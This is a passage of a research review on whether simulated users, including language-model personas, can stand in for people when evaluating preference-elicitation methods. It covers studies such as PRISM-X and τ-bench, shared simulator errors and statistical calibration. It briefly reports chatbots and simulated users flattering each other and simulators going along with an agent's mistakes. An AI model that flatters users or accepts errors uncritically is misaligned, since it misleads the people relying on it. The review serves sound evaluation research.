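Drawing simulated users' weights uniformly from a range centered on zero exaggerates how much the questions add to what a designer could have guessed. Keswani and colleagues drew each weight from −1 to 1 in this way, so opposite tastes were equally common. The more popular option in a pair then gets only about half the votes, and a learner can beat chance only by asking questions. Real people agree more than this. In the batch study by Bıyık and Sadigh, for example, most participants wanted similar driving.

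Researchers can make simulated users less ideal. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) adds a 10% chance of a wrong answer, however different the options are. Under Bradley-Terry alone, a user picks an option that is worse by 6 only about once in 400 choices. With the added errors, this happens about once in ten. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020), the learner assumes a constant error rate, while the simulated users err more often when two options are similar. The learner still did well, so it can tolerate this particular mismatch. Keswani and colleagues violated several more assumptions in the same way, but a simulation can only include violations that its designer thought of.

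Results with people sometimes agree with the simulations. In the mini-golf study by Bıyık and colleagues, the learner that had done best in simulation also did best with ten people. Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) found partial agreement in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*. In their method, users adjust targets and strict limits, such as a maximum radiation dose, instead of comparing options. With simulated users, who adjusted the limits by fixed rules, it usually beat comparisons and rankings. When 21 people used the methods to choose magazine covers, it was ahead of pairwise comparisons and full rankings by the second round, but not significantly ahead of partial rankings ($p=0.07$). People also found it more mentally demanding than pairwise comparisons (3.75 against 2.75 out of 5), a drawback that did not appear in the simulations.

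### A language model as the user

A language model can answer open-ended questions and edit text, which a formula can't do. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested whether it does so as people would. GPT-4o summarised Wikipedia articles for a given audience, such as children watching television, and the user edited each summary to suit that audience. One method gave GPT-4o the user's last five edits as examples, another kept a written list of preferences inferred from the edits, and the baseline did not learn from the edits.

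When GPT-4o also played the user, both learning methods beat the baseline after one edit and then stopped improving. With 30 people as users, the method that used examples showed no significant improvement across ten summaries. The method that kept a list did improve, but only eight people remained in that group, and they mostly just cut sentences. Gröner and Chiou suspect that this method's longer loading times led the more careful participants to drop out.

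GPT-4o's edits were more extreme and more consistent than people's, which made its preferences easier to infer. Its summaries for children averaged 157 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 88 for people's. GPT-4o was also both the writer and the editor, which may have made the editor easier to imitate.

The human result is weak evidence that the learning methods don't work. Only 13 people used the method with examples, and the researchers excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished the study. They had also shortened the task from 20 summaries to 10 because the simulated users' results levelled off early. If people's preferences take longer to learn, 10 summaries may have been too few for an improvement to appear.

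### The simulated half of PRISM-X

Kirk and colleagues ran a much larger comparison alongside their experiment with four chatbots. They used GPT-4o to simulate each participant, based on the person's demographic details, their description of how an AI should behave and their account of their own values. In one condition, the simulated user read the person's actual conversations with the four models and ranked the models. In the other, it received only the topic instructions and held its own conversations before ranking the models. The second condition is closer to replacing people, since nobody needs to talk to the chatbots first.

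The researchers estimated an overall score for each model from all the rankings and compared the scores from simulated users with those from people. They also checked how often a simulated user ranked the same model first as the person it simulated. For comparison, they measured how often a person's own ranking and ratings in the same round put the same model first.

| | Ranks the person's conversations | Holds its own conversations | People themselves | Chance |
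|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's overall scores | 0.99 | 0.98 | – | – |
| Same favourite as the person | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% | 25% |
| First-placed model ranked best | 33.8% | 44.9% | 24.1% | 25% |
| Last-placed model ranked best | 15.0% | 7.2% | 28.6% | 25% |

The correlations are based on only four models, so they are less impressive than they look. Simulated users who held their own conversations put all four in the right order. Those who read people's conversations swapped the top two, which people had also rated almost equally.

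A simulation can get the totals right while predicting individual choices little better than chance. Suppose 60% of people prefer model A to model B, and a simulator picks A for a random 60% of them. Its total is right, but it matches only 52% of individual choices, because $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52$. Something similar may have happened in PRISM-X. After the full conversations, people ranked the model with individual profiles first about a third of the time, so always naming that model would have matched people's favourites about as often as the simulated users who held their own conversations did.

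A preference elicitation method that learns a simulated user's preferences perfectly will still often be wrong about the real person, because the simulated user's answers often differ from that person's.

The last two rows of the table show the position bias. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order of the models, so the bias did not favour any model overall, though it made individual rankings less accurate. In a test of elicitation methods, however, the bias could favour one method. Some algorithms include their current best guess in every query, and if that guess always came first, a simulated user with this bias would tend to confirm it, whether or not it was right.

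Simulated users also favoured general debates such as remote work and universal basic income, while topics such as abortion and recent news came up almost only in human conversations. They flattered the chatbots more, and the chatbots' replies were more flattering too. In human conversations, flattery from either side led to slightly more from the other, but with simulated users, more flattery from the user led to less from the chatbot. A simulation would therefore be a poor way to study how flattery builds up between people and chatbots.

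Kirk and colleagues simulated users by giving an older model a simple persona prompt. Their results apply to this common method, but researchers have since trained models specifically to imitate users, and these may do better.

### Customers who make it easy

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent changes flights or handles returns for a user. People and simulators received the same 165 tasks and dealt with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

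The simulators were easier to help than people. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1% had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% contained a polite phrase, compared with 15%. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once and to go along with the agent's mistakes. In one task, returning an air purifier, the person typed just a name and postcode when asked to identify themselves, couldn't say which order they meant and needed eight turns. GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished the same task in three turns.

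Simulators also judged the agent differently than people did. GPT-5.1 rated it as much more human-like, but was slightly less likely to mark the agent's task as completed.

More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Zhou and colleagues combined their measures into an index from 0 to 100, on which the best simulator scored 76.0 and people compared with other people scored 92.7. Four models trained for simulation or human-like behaviour did no better than the best general-purpose models. Telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration made it more realistic in some ways but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

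The human data also have limits. Participants were playing customers, as the simulators were, and a language model removed conversations in which they played the role badly. If this removed the least cooperative people, the real gap is larger. The success rates come from an automatic check of the final database, but people judged that 71% of the conversations that failed this check had succeeded. Zhou and colleagues also tested people with only one agent, so their study shows that simulators inflate success but not whether they would rank several agents incorrectly.

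### Errors that simulators share

One safeguard is to use several simulators and trust a result when they agree. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested this on opinion surveys. Six language models answered 60 questions as random people from each of 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared the results with real survey data. Some estimates were proportions, such as the share of Germans who choose a certain answer. Others were differences, such as how much larger that share is in Germany than in Japan. An estimate counted as wrong if it was off by more than 10 percentage points.

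The study measured disagreement by how far the six estimates lay from their average. A wrong estimate had more disagreement than an acceptable one 71% of the time for proportions and 87% of the time for differences, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Disagreement between simulators can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose 50% of people in one country agree with a statement, but the six simulators' estimates range from 68% to 72%. The estimates are close together, yet all are about 20 points too high. If the simulators also overestimate agreement in a second country by 20 points, the shared error cancels when the two countries are compared. The remaining error mostly differs between simulators, so it shows up as disagreement.

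Zerhoudi found that the simulators shared 58% of the variation in their errors, and that 65% of this shared part was the same in every country. To check that this constant error was real, Zerhoudi estimated it from seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five, which reduced the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 points. The simulators still disagreed as much as before, because subtracting the same number from all six estimates doesn't change the differences between them.

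Cancellation did not make the differences accurate. Their average error was 16.6 points, compared with 19.9 for proportions. Of the differences with a clear verdict, 63.7% were wrong. If researchers had sent the 20% with the most disagreement to be checked with people, 54.8% of the rest would still have been wrong. Disagreement is therefore useful for deciding what to check first, but differences with low disagreement also need to be checked.

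### When a ranking of methods carries over

A comparison of two elicitation methods is also a difference, so part of the simulator's error can cancel. Write $H$ for a method's accuracy with people, $S$ for its accuracy in simulation and $e$ for the error $S-H$. Then

$$S_A-S_B=(H_A-H_B)+(e_A-e_B)$$

If the simulator inflates both methods' scores equally, the last bracket is zero and the simulated difference is correct, even though both scores are too high. The ranking is also correct if the simulator's errors for the two methods differ by less than the true gap between them. In the example below, pairwise queries work better with people, but a simulator that mainly inflates the interview's score reverses the ranking.

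| | Open-ended interview | Pairwise queries |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with people | 70% | 74% |
| Simulated accuracy, both inflated by 8 points | 78% | 82% |
| Simulated accuracy, inflated by 14 and 4 points | 84% | 78% |

The reversal is plausible for these two methods because a simulated user who volunteers information and never tires of typing would help an open-ended interview more than a choice between two options, which leaves little room for extra detail. Using six simulators wouldn't solve this if they were all equally talkative. Simulation errors should be more similar for two methods that use the same kind of query and differ only in how they choose it, although one method's queries may still be harder for people to answer.

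Small errors in simulated responses can still bias a study's results. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains that errors averaging zero overall bias a comparison between two conditions if they are positive in one and negative in the other. It cites a demonstration in which a language model's labels were 90% accurate but biased an estimated effect by about 30%.

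Simulation is still useful before a human study because it can expose broken code, confusing instructions or a stopping rule that never triggers. Simulated users with random weights can also rule out an algorithm that fails even when all its assumptions hold. Hullman and colleagues discuss using language models similarly, to pick promising designs to test with people. But a simulator may reject a method that people would have done well with, and nobody will find out if only the methods that did best in simulation go on to the human study.

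### Checking the simulator with a small human sample

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) sets out the conditions that must hold for a comparison of two methods on simulated users to give the same result as one on people. Researchers can learn from human data how to convert simulated scores into human ones, so the simulator doesn't have to match people's scores. But the same conversion must work for both methods, meaning that for people with the same background and simulated score, the human score must not depend on which method was used. The conversion must also stay the same for new simulated users.

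Researchers can test the first condition. Suppose 40 people each use both methods, and a language model given each person's profile does the same. The researchers use half of the people to learn a single conversion from simulated to human scores for both methods, then check its predictions for the other half. If people score on average 6 points below the prediction with the interview and 6 points above it with pairwise queries, the simulator favours the interview, and its ranking can't be trusted. If both average differences are near zero, the test provides some evidence for the ranking.

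With 20 people in the second half and prediction errors that vary by 10 points, the test would reliably detect an average error only if it were about 6 points or larger. Passing the test doesn't prove that the condition holds, especially for a method that wasn't in the test. Using data from the Upworthy Research Archive, Persson and colleagues found that raw simulated answers recovered only 39% of the human effect, and that calibration with human data closed the gap.

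If people have tried both methods, their own results already show which one is better. The simulation can then make the estimate more precise through a method called prediction-powered inference. For a comparison of two methods, it gives

$$\hat\Delta=\bar h-\lambda\,(\bar s_{\text{same}}-\bar s_{\text{many}})$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average difference between the methods for the people tested, $\bar s_{\text{same}}$ is the average difference in simulations of those people, and $\bar s_{\text{many}}$ is the average difference for many other simulated users from the same population. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the simulation counts. Suppose method A leads by 4 points with people, by 9 in the simulations of those people and by 7 in the large simulation. The sample probably contains more people than usual who suit method A, so with $\lambda=0.5$ the estimate falls to $4-0.5\times(9-7)=3$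 points.

The gain depends on how well the simulator predicts individuals. If the human and simulated differences have a correlation of $\rho$, the gain is at most equivalent to multiplying the number of people by $1/(1-\rho^2)$. With a correlation of 0.35, 40 people become equivalent to at most about 46. Hullman and colleagues report similar gains in practice. In a study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to adding at most 1,275 human decisions.

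A small human sample is most useful when there are too many methods to test them all with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then testing them with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. For elicitation methods, the human test should include each form of query, a baseline of random queries and at least one method that did poorly in simulation. If the differences between these methods are about the same with people as in simulation, the simulated ranking of similar methods not tested with people is more believable. A method that asks a new kind of question would need its own test with people.
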